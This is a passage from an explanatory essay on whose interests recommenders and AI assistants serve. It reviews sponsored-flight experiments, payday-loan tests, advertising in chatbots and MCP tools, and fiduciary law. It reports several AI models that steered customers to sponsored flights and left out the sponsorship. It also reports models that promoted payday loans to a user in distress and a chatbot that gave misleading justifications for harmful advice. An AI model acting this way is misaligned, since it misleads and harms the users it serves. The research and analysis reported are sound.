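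To find out how people felt about conversations like these, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or made value judgements against their own values, probably because many of them had expressed regret. Ratings seem to reflect this kind of harm only once the user has noticed it.

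This compares different conversations, and people choose whether to rate them. It can't show how the same users would have rated an answer that encouraged them to think for themselves. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the high ratings would reflect what they want.

The researchers then tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict human preferences and to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how often that happened. So the model was less biased than raw user ratings would suggest, but it offered little protection.

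### Suggestions nobody asked for

Proactive assistants start the exchange themselves. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, at first for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Once a day, Pulse uses past chats and saved memories to find information that might interest the user, and presents it as a set of cards. At launch, users could tell it what to look for, rate each card, and let it read their email and calendar. Google began testing a similar assistant, CC, that December. It reads the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive, sends a summary of the day ahead every morning, and can draft emails.

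Assistants can also draw on other records. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that Meta's assistant uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Someone who asks an assistant how to stop a tap leaking already knows what they want, and can judge the answer by whether the tap still drips. But suppose the assistant reads a message about the leak, finds a free Saturday in the user's calendar and suggests visiting a kitchen showroom. If the user goes and comes home wanting a new kitchen, the suggestion will look like an excellent prediction, even though the user had no such want when the assistant made the suggestion.

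Many unrequested suggestions avoid this problem because they serve a goal the person already has. A traveller whose passport expires before a planned trip would want to know, but may not think to ask. The more a suggestion depends on the assistant's guess about a person's goal, the less a favourable response shows that the guess was right.

In the advice setting of the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users were only considering something harmful, and after training, the chatbot greatly increased how often they did it. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from GPT-4o advisers that had been given a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

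In both studies, the conversation was about a decision the person already faced. To test the effect of unprompted suggestions, a developer could withhold a random half of them and check some weeks later whether people who had received the showroom suggestion were searching for kitchens more often than those who had not.

### What an assistant can do that a feed can't

The case for assistants is strongest when the problem is that a system measures users' wants poorly. Someone who watches a tap review for six minutes out of boredom can't easily tell a feed that they were only bored, but can tell an assistant in one sentence. Liu and colleagues point out that people can also state temporary wishes and limits, such as avoiding emotionally intense content this week or putting durability before prestige when shopping.

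An assistant can also keep its profile of the user in plain language, so that the user can read it, correct it, and see which parts the assistant has only inferred. Liu and colleagues want such profiles to cover current goals, exceptions and what the assistant may do without asking, as well as lasting tastes. But they warn that a fuller and more readable profile exposes more of a person's life to anyone who can access it. They propose these profiles as a direction for research and haven't tested them with users.

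Some evidence suggests that what users say about themselves can make an assistant more honest. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, messages from fictional users who didn't seem open to disagreement led to inappropriate agreement 34% of the time, compared with 14% when the users signalled that they welcomed disagreement. People who want candid advice may therefore get more of it by saying so, but those who most need correcting may be the least likely to ask.

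Users can also ask an assistant to explain itself, but the explanation may be wrong. Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before each answer. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had rewarded only the user's approval. It would probably have given a similarly reassuring answer to a user who asked why it had recommended something.

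A clarifying question is a more dependable advantage, because it leaves the decision with the user. The assistant that reads about the leak can ask whether the person wants to repair or replace the tap, and Alice's can ask whether her doctor has changed the advice. But *CharacterFlywheel* found that people tend to rate the final answer, not the question that led to it, so developers who want an assistant to ask such questions need to reward asking in some other way.

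## Whom does a system favour when someone other than the user pays?

An assistant can predict exactly what a user wants and still recommend something else, because the company that runs it earns more that way. The commission on the tap review was a small example. Flights are a clearer one, because two flights can be almost identical except for their price and what the airline pays the booking site.

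### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

Suppose a booking site's assistant can offer two flights to someone travelling from New York to Mumbai. Both take about the same time, and the traveller would pay up to $1,500 for either. One costs $600 and earns the site nothing. The other costs $1,300, and the airline pays the site a 10% commission, or $130.

The assistant could score each flight with a weighted sum, as a feed does, but of the traveller's benefit and the site's commission:

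score = β × (value to the traveller − price) + γ × commission

The traveller gains $900 from the cheap flight and $200 from the sponsored one, so the cheap flight scores 900β and the sponsored flight scores 200β + 130γ.

| Weight on commission (γ), when β is 1 | Score of the cheap flight | Score of the sponsored flight | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 200 | Cheap |
| 1 | 900 | 330 | Cheap |
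| 5 | 900 | 850 | Cheap |
| 6 | 900 | 980 | Sponsored |

The recommendation flips when γ is about 5.4 times β (700 divided by 130). To recommend the sponsored flight, the site would have to value a dollar of commission more than five times as highly as a dollar of the traveller's money. That sounds reassuring, but the flip comes much sooner when the sponsored flight is only slightly dearer:

γ/β at the flip = extra price ÷ commission

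If the sponsored flight cost $650, the traveller would lose $50 and the site would earn $65. The system would recommend that flight if it gave the site's dollar more than 0.77 times the weight of the traveller's, so it could do so even while giving the traveller's dollar more weight. A platform with moderate weights might therefore overcharge people often, but it would rarely overcharge them by much.

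*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to describe how language models choose between such flights. The rule divides the price by the traveller's wealth, because $700 matters less to someone with more money. If a traveller is ten times richer, the system switches to the sponsored flight at a tenth of the weight. A system that treats everyone's benefit as equally important therefore still steers rich people towards the sponsored flight before poorer people.

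### What holds a platform back

A site that gives the traveller's benefit no weight may still recommend the cheap flight if it wants repeat business, because someone who pays more than twice the going price may well find out and might then leave. Suppose losing a customer costs the site $400 in future commissions, and *d* is the chance the traveller discovers the overcharge and leaves. Recommending the $1,300 flight then earns the site $130 − $400*d* on average, which is a loss if *d* is above about a third.

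With the $650 flight, the site earns 65 − 400*d* dollars per recommendation, where *d* is the share of users who notice the overcharge and leave. Few people would notice that they had paid $50 too much, and if 5% noticed and left, the site would still make $45. Reputation therefore protects people best against large overcharges on things they buy often and can easily compare.

Competition helps by letting customers compare prices and switch. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, expect price-comparison services to limit how much assistants can overcharge, as Skyscanner and Kayak did for airfares. But a comparison site funded by commissions has the same conflict of interest. Services like legal advice are also harder to compare, because the customer may never learn how good the alternatives were. And an assistant that has stored years of someone's plans and habits is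 harder to leave than a booking site.

Concern for its reputation can even discourage a company from being honest about advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people asked an assistant for a product and saw a notice that the product was advertised. The notice made the assistant seem less neutral, and people trusted it less. A company that discloses its advertising may therefore lose trust that a less open competitor keeps, at least until someone exposes the competitor.

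These restraints failed in the case of Google's shopping service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page on average. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Users had little reason to complain, because they couldn't see what they were missing, and few used another search engine.

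Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish self-preferencing in which no outsider pays from paid advertising. A platform can also favour its own paying customers, as Twitter did when it multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts. The user may be unable to tell these cases apart, because each just moves one item above another.

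### Twenty-three models on a booking site

Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models on the flight example. They told each model that it was the assistant on a booking website and asked it to favour three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest either a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one costing $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer, and whether the model reasoned before answering. The figures here come from the first version of the paper, published in April. The researchers revised it in August 2026.

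Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Claude's figure is an average over two settings, and with extended thinking on, Claude never suggested the sponsored flight. Two other wordings of the site's instruction gave similar results.

Some of the customers were well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a partner in a consulting firm, while others worked in fast food or a warehouse. Maier and colleagues found that, on average, the models suggested the sponsored flight to richer customers in 64.1% of trials and to poorer ones in 48.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper's appendix gives rates of 65% and 8%, but the main text gives 0% for poorer customers. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points and had no clear effect for poorer ones.

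The richer customers were going to a concert or on holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with a family or housing problem, so the models may have responded partly to the purpose of the trip rather than to wealth. In a separate test, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had. When the customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models still suggested the sponsored one in 21% of trials on average.

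Wu and colleagues also found that some models were harder on poorer customers in other tests, which may seem less fair than charging the rich more. They point out that people might have to pretend to be richer or poorer to get good advice.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in up to 94% of trials. The result for Claude 4.5 Opus is uncertain because the rates in the paper's text (28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones) don't match those in its table (56% to 90%).

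The models misled customers mainly by leaving things out, and the researchers found no false statements about either flight. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and hid the price in 21%. Most of the models that hid prices were older or weaker, but this wasn't true of those that hid sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus left the sponsorship out at least 95% of the time, even though it had mostly avoided sponsored flights in the first experiment.

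The figures on disclosure are less reliable than the others, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer made the sponsorship clear. Maier and colleagues later had three judges assess the same 1,000 answers from other models. Two judges found undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of the answers, and the third found it in only 5%. The judges agreed much more closely on whether an answer mentioned the sponsored flight at all, finding that 42% to 47% did.

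### Were the models only following instructions?

One could object that the models only followed the site's instructions. A shop assistant who promotes a brand on the owner's orders isn't deciding to cheat anyone, and if the customer gets a bad deal, the owner is to blame.

Some of the evidence supports this. To separate a model's habits from its response to money, Wu and colleagues fitted the following equation to its choices:

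P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price)/wealth + γ × commission)

Here σ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1, α is the model's basic tendency to suggest the sponsored flight, and β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's loss and the site's gain. Most models had a fairly strong basic tendency to suggest the sponsored flight and also responded to the customer's loss. They responded less consistently to the commission, though some already chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

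Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with 100 trials for each combination of wealth and commission.

| Customer's wealth | Sponsored flight suggested at 1% commission | At 10% commission | At 20% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| $50,000 | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| $200,000 | 93% | 88% | 90% |

A commission 20 times as high made practically no difference, so the model wasn't weighing the site's profit against the customer's benefit, as the scoring rule does. It seems to have favoured sponsors because the site asked it to, except when the customer clearly couldn't afford the flight.

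Telling a model to serve the customer does not always stop it from favouring sponsored options, so obedience is probably not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's interest, only in the site's, or equally in both. Most models moved in the intended direction, but many stopped well short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often suggested the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking moved away from sponsored flights whichever sentence the researchers added.

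The original request to favour sponsors was still in the prompt, so a model that only partly stopped favouring them may have been compromising between two instructions. That can't explain why the two GPT models became more likely to suggest the sponsored flight. In a similar test of GPT-4o by Maier and colleagues, the rate was 45% with no added sentence, 26% when the model was told to serve only the customer, and 47% when told to serve only the site. By default, then, GPT-4o behaved almost as if it had been told to serve only the site.

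Whom an assistant works for also affects how it treats labels. Experiments have found that AI agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), Wadi and Ma found in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) that this tendency weakens when the agent's instructions say it acts for a booking platform. The label may therefore protect people less when they use a platform's agent than when they use their own.

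The payday loan results are the hardest to explain as obedience. These short-term, expensive loans are often taken by people with poor credit, who may end up trapped in debt. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two such lenders only when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user then described a money problem, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or having gambled away their life savings.

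Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in more than 60% of trials, and some did so every time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. In another of the situations, the user needs insulin for a younger brother, and an expensive loan might be better than nothing. It is much harder to see how one would help someone who has just gambled away everything. The instruction allowed the models to stay silent, so any model that recommended a loan to the gambler misjudged or ignored his interests.

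Maier and colleagues found the same problem in 12 models, ten of which had not been in the original study. Two OpenAI models promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase like "payday loan", so warnings about these loans would also count as promotion. They read 30 answers and estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error of around 10%. The rates would still be very high with an error that large.

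So the objection is partly right about flights, and the website shares the responsibility. But customers can't see the site's instructions, and some models served customers badly even when those instructions favoured them.

### What the user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested what happens when customers add a short request to the message about flights. They tried four requests on ten models with public weights and on two from OpenAI.

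| Added to the customer's message (paraphrased) | Sponsored flight suggested by the ten open models | By the two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

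The customer's request for a table worked best. On average it almost removed the effect, though one small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, still suggested the sponsored flight 8% of the time. For GPT-4o, the request worked better than the site's own instruction to serve only the customer.

The request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, so the customer had already made the decision, although the paper's title suggests that asking for a table is enough. The request for an independent adviser is a better test of whether someone can get loyal advice by asking for it, because it left the decision to the model. The model still chose the sponsored flight in about a fifth of those trials.

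People often ask an assistant for help because they don't know what to look for. A traveller can ask for the cheapest flight, but someone choosing a lawyer or a treatment may not know which request would protect them. The researchers tested these requests only on flights, and doubt that comparing options would help a person in financial distress who needs money immediately.

### Adverts woven into the answer

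People have to notice an advert before they can protect themselves from it. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised adverts into its answers and tested it with 179 people in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). Pouryousef and colleagues report that users often failed to recognise the adverts, even when an answer carried a disclosure.

Standard quality tests would barely have revealed the adverts either. *Ads that Talk Back* reports that instructing a model to serve them lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Qiu and Mei cite it among several studies suggesting that people can find answers with embedded adverts at least as helpful as answers without them.

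This makes reputation a weaker check, because ratings and return visits wouldn't show that users were buying things that suited them less well. We can't tell from the study how often that would happen in everyday use, where people spend their own money and have more time to become suspicious.

An assistant can also favour an advertiser without mentioning a product. Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence. At the most visible level, the answer names a product. Below that, the assistant can describe a whole category favourably, such as by presenting a new kitchen as an investment. It can direct the user towards an action that suits the advertiser, for example by opening a shopping tool when the user wanted repair instructions. Over many conversations, it can also change what the user wants. They define the influence on any one choice as a difference between two probabilities:

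influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here *x* is the promoted product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation and π the commercial intervention, while ∅ means there is no intervention. "Do" means that someone deliberately switches the intervention on or off instead of comparing cases that happened to differ. If an assistant recommends a certain tap in 12% of conversations with the intervention off and in 15% with it on, the influence is 3 percentage points.

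This definition works even if the answer contains no visible advert, but usually only the company can run the comparison, because only it can switch the intervention off.

### Who sells advertising in assistants

The advertising that large companies sell today is much more restrained than what the experiments tested. The table combines the companies' own descriptions of their advertising, which Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026, with a detail about Google from Ji and colleagues.

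| Service | What the company sells or promises | Data it uses to choose adverts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled adverts below the answer on the Free and Go plans | The conversation, and for personalised adverts also past chats and responses to adverts |
| Microsoft Copilot | Adverts below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation | The whole conversation in that session |
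| Google AI Overviews | Adverts above or below the generated summary, and within it in some countries | The search query and the content of the summary |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping, with no disclosed paid placement in chats | Chats with the assistant can affect adverts on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Direct purchases, with a statement that advertisers can't pay to appear among related products | Not applicable |
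| Claude | No adverts, no influence by advertisers on answers, and no product placement that the user didn't ask for | Not applicable |

OpenAI introduced adverts in early 2026. Ji and colleagues report that, according to the company, the adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August. Advertisers bid for space, but relevance to the conversation also affects who wins. OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

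An independent audit by Lurie and colleagues (2026) supports part of this. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, who know of no other audit of adverts in a deployed chatbot, it found ChatGPT's adverts below the answer and separate from its text. But an advert's position doesn't show whether advertising has affected the answer. Testing for such an effect would require comparing answers with and without the commercial relationship.

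A chat without adverts can still serve advertisers. Someone who tells Meta's assistant about a leaking tap may later see adverts for kitchens on another Meta service. Even if the assistant's advice were excellent, the conversation would help someone else sell to the user.

Adverts can also reach users through the tools that assistants use. Many assistants connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a shopping service returns a list with a paid product at the top, the assistant reads the list and decides what to tell the user. Pouryousef and colleagues searched for such adverts in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers (0.57%). Their count is a minimum, because they couldn't examine servers that require a login.

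The adverts that the researchers did find were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of 6,499 adverts carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Most of the adverts they could trace came from the server operators, often as links that earn the operators a commission. Many of these links may point to products that the service would have listed anyway.

An assistant whose maker sells no adverts could therefore still pass one on without detecting it. Even if the tool labels a result as sponsored, the assistant may omit the label from its answer, as many models did in the booking experiment. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard format, so that the app can show the mark to the user whatever the model writes.

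### Advertising or subscription?

Charging users directly removes the advertiser from the scoring rule, but it excludes people who can't or won't pay. Ji and colleagues study this trade-off with an economic model of a platform that has no competitors. The platform offers plans that differ in answer quality, amount of advertising and price. Adverts bring in money but make the service less useful, and better answers cost more to produce.

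Users differ in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ between 0 and 1. The platform doesn't know any individual's θ, so a good cheap plan may tempt people who would have paid for an expensive one. To account for this loss, the model uses a "virtual value":

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users whose value is at most θ, and f(θ) measures how common users with that value are. If all values are equally common, v(θ) is 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A platform funded only by subscriptions would then offer nothing to the lower half of users, even though they would benefit somewhat from the service and might pay a little for it.

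The main argument for advertising is that it can make it profitable to serve some people who would otherwise have no useful service, and the model supports this. But when partly ad-supported and ad-free plans exist side by side, people on both kinds of plan are worse off than they would be under subscriptions alone.

Adverts in a basic plan can harm people who never see them, by letting the platform charge more for the premium plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demanding user values the premium plan at $40 and the basic plan at $20, and that the basic plan costs $8. The user would gain $12 from the basic plan, so the platform can charge at most $28 for premium. The platform then adds adverts to the basic plan and cuts its price to $6. The adverts lower the plan's value to this user to $15, so the user would now gain only $9 from it, and the platform can charge up to $31 for the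 same premium plan.

In the model, a moderate limit on advertising can also be better for users overall than either no limit or a ban. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the platform to offer premium users a better deal. A ban removes the money that paid for serving users on the cheapest plans. The best limit depends on quantities that the model doesn't estimate for any real assistant.

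In the model, cheaper computing leads to better answers and less advertising for some users. But total advertising revenue can still rise if computing costs fall far enough, because a better assistant makes the remaining adverts more valuable. The researchers assume this link between quality and advertising revenue and don't measure it.

Competition could change these results, since a rival could undercut the $31 premium plan. People may also respond to advertising by telling the assistant less. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistant introduced adverts. Those who told the assistant less would get less suitable advice, even if advertisers never influenced an answer.

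The model assumes that each user places a fixed value on quality, and it counts the harm from advertising as a loss of useful service, so it leaves out adverts that change what people want. A subscription wouldn't rule out such changes, because a company that relies on renewals still earns more from users who come to depend on its assistant.

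## What could bind a system to its user's interests?

Engineers can penalise a recommender for shifting its users' preferences, rank posts by what people say in surveys, and keep adverts out of an assistant's answers. But these measures last only as long as the company wants them to. To bind a company, someone else must be able to enforce a duty or rule against it, or users must be able to choose what they see with their own software.

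### What a doctor or a trustee owes

The law has long dealt with experts who have power over the people they serve. A patient can't check a surgeon's work, and the beneficiary of a trust can't follow every investment. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a fiduciary as an agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person who employs them, the principal. Loyalty means putting the principal's interests before one's own, and care means working to the standard people can expect of an expert.

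Legal scholars justify these duties in two ways. One argument is that people who hand over their bodies, money or secrets are vulnerable to harm. The economic argument is that no contract can cover every decision a trustee will face, and trying to negotiate one would cost more than it was worth. A broad duty fills the gaps, because a court can ask afterwards whether the trustee did what the two sides would have agreed on.

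Courts and legislators work out specific duties for each profession. Lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest, and doctors must keep confidences and get informed consent. In many US states, trustees must follow the "prudent investor rule", which ties their investment decisions to modern portfolio theory rather than their own intuition. A trustee with several beneficiaries may treat them unequally, but not out of self-interest or favouritism.

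Benthall and Shekman see the same gaps in the contracts between platforms and users. Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept. A system trained to maximise ad clicks could even learn to present its interface so that people consent without understanding the terms, although nobody designed it to do this.

### Should a platform be a fiduciary?

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating many online companies as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies encourage people to trust them with information, and users can't monitor what the companies do with it. Balkin expected their duties to be more limited than a doctor's and to depend on the kind of trust each one invites. He also argued that governments could enforce such duties without violating the US constitution's guarantee of free speech.

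In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill based on this idea, and a new version followed in 2021.

The best-known critics are Lina Khan and David Pozen. In *Symposium*, a summary of their 2019 article, they point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Users' interests often conflict with shareholders' interests, so a duty to users would divide the directors' loyalties. They doubt that anyone could resolve this conflict in the users' favour while advertisers remain the only customers who pay, and Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business model.

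Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors is poor. A doctor needs intimate information to give individual advice, whereas Facebook provides access to a communications network and demands personal data in return. Patients broadly understand what they are agreeing to, but in surveys over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests.

This part of the critique is weaker when applied to conversational assistants. An assistant gives individual advice and often needs to know about a person's health or debts to give it well. It resembles a doctor or a lawyer more than it resembles a social network, even if its users know as little about its business as a social network's users do.

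In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), the corporate law scholar Andrew Tuch answers the objection about shareholders by arguing that directors must run a company within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors' duties to the company would require them to comply. Financial firms already operate this way. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, owes them fiduciary duties while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Tuch also doesn't think a strong temptation to exploit customers rules out a duty of loyalty, since such temptations are often the reason for imposing one.

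Tuch concedes that a strict duty might cut off some of a platform's income. This seems to be the real disagreement, because a duty would change little unless it restricted behavioural advertising, and that would change the business. Khan and Pozen fear a weak duty most. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they warn that the fiduciary idea encourages complacency about the platforms' power and could displace more ambitious regulation.

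Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog favour a stronger version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020). They propose that a company act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to it, but only to the extent of that exposure. The duty would mainly ban companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with those interests. They cite personalised technologies as the main example of services that promise to satisfy people's wants but end up delivering those people to advertisers.

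Critics called this too vague. Hartzog and Richards (2022) replied in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* by proposing more specific rules for five activities, including personalisation and influencing people. Their proposal follows the approach of courts, which have given trustees and lawyers narrower duties, although those took a long time to develop.

Directors of US companies may already have a duty that sounds similar. Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, argue that Delaware law requires directors to make sure that their company's use of data is lawful and sustainable. But directors owe this duty to the company, so while it might stop a platform from taking legal risks with its users' data, it doesn't require the platform to put those users first.

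### Loyal software

A company could accept such a duty and still deploy an assistant that breaks it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, therefore apply the idea to the software itself. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious, and puts the user's interests first. They also want users or auditors to be able to see the system's objectives and preferably adjust how it balances goals such as price, speed and privacy.

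Aguirre and colleagues don't think a law requiring companies to disclose conflicts of interest is enough, because companies will either bury the notices in terms that nobody reads or show them so often that people stop noticing them. The group also doubts that competition alone would produce loyal assistants, because people have often preferred fast, easy and free services to private and transparent ones.

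One of their criteria is less convincing. They say a loyal assistant would ideally learn its user's values from revealed preferences, asking for input as needed. But an assistant that learned mainly from behaviour could mistake boredom for interest, or serve a taste that it had created itself. It could fail its user in these ways without having any conflict of interest.

On funding, they recommend that a company charge for the assistant itself, for example through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than earn money from what the assistant does. This would remove the reason to favour a sponsor, but the company would still gain from users' dependence.

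Too much loyalty could also harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a case from Stuart Russell in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the visitor's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant would share its user's concern for other people, and would be required to show a minimum level of concern even if its user had little.

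Benthall and Shekman turn the legal duties into a procedure for designers. The designer establishes what the system is for, identifies its principals, and works out what is in their best interests. If the principals want different things, the designer decides how to combine their interests. The designer then aligns the system with those interests (loyalty) and checks it against good professional practice (care). Much of this work falls outside engineering, including deciding who the principal is. On the booking site that Wu and colleagues simulated, nobody had settled whether it was the site or the traveller.

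### A loan with a sponsor

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are $300 short on the rent and will get paid in two weeks. A payday lender charges $45 for a loan of that size, which amounts to 390% a year, and pays the assistant's maker $30 for each new customer. A credit union charges $6, and the landlord might agree to wait. (The figures are invented.)

A rule that requires only disclosure would let the assistant suggest only the payday lender, as long as it labelled the suggestion as sponsored. Liu and colleagues think people will accept sponsorship only under stricter conditions. It must be clearly marked and must not override what the user asked for, and users must be able to tell which options merely qualified and which paid for preference. If a user asked for the cheapest way to cover the rent, the assistant could then not offer the payday lender as the only answer.

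A duty of loyalty would stop the commission from affecting the answer. In the scoring rule for flights, this means setting the weight on commission, γ, to zero, whereas disclosure lets the company set it as high as it likes. Under this duty, the assistant would suggest talking to the landlord and then the credit union, though it might still mention the payday lender to someone with no other option.

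Care also requires an adviser to find out enough about a person's situation before recommending debt. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested promoted payday lenders even to a user who had gambled away their life savings. That would be a failure of care even if no lender had paid for the promotion.

A single answer rarely proves disloyalty, because the system might have mentioned the payday lender even without a commission. Qiu and Mei argue that a commercial influence is trustworthy only if outsiders can detect it, estimate its effect and contest it. The company could estimate the effect by comparing answers with and without the commission. Trustees have to keep records and account for what they did, and a similar duty could require companies to run such tests and keep the results.

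The duty gives less guidance if the user hears about the credit union and still wants the payday loan, perhaps because it arrives within the hour. An obedient assistant would arrange the loan, but one that had to act in the user's best interests might refuse, and would then face the same problem as the assistant that Alice asked for fast food. Aguirre and colleagues admit that a person's best interests are hard to measure and can conflict with each other. They suggest separating such cases from clear disloyalty, in which the user gets a worse decision and the maker gets a kickback. A court could punish the maker for taking a kickback without deciding what would be best for the user.

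### What European law says about design

The European Union has mostly chosen specific rules instead of a general duty. Three articles of its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, matter most for feeds.

Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers.

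Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering its content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the place where the content appears.

Article 38 applies to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommenders, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

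None of these three articles specifies what a platform must maximise. The video service that gave purchases a weight of 50 could comply with Article 27 by explaining that expected purchases matter a great deal. Article 38 would let its users opt out of the profile, but they would lose whatever the profile did for them. Alibaba's customers clicked on far fewer recommendations when its home page couldn't use personal data. The law lets people refuse a profile that serves the platform's objective, but it doesn't give them the option of keeping the profile with a different objective.

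These articles also fit assistants poorly. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, which doesn't obviously describe a chatbot that talks with each user privately.

The EU's AI Act covers assistants as well as feeds. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

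The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply to an assistant that steers people in financial distress towards ruinous loans. It doesn't require proof of intent if the assistant has the effect of distorting their behaviour, which matters because systems can learn to manipulate people without being instructed to. But the ban's threshold of significant harm would exclude most of the failures in this field, such as when a traveller overpays by $50 or a feed gradually makes someone want a new kitchen.

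### What courts and regulators have done

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the DSA. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to save that choice. Until then, the apps had gone back to the profiled feed when people reopened them. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It ruled in interim proceedings, which don't settle the law for good.

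The dispute matters because defaults have large effects, as Meta's own test of hidden like counts showed. If an app keeps resetting a choice, even people who have made that choice end up back on the default.

The European Commission has gone further in its case against TikTok, which concerns the design of the whole app. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. It also found that people could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. TikTok can contest the preliminary finding, and the Commission can impose a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, only in a final decision.

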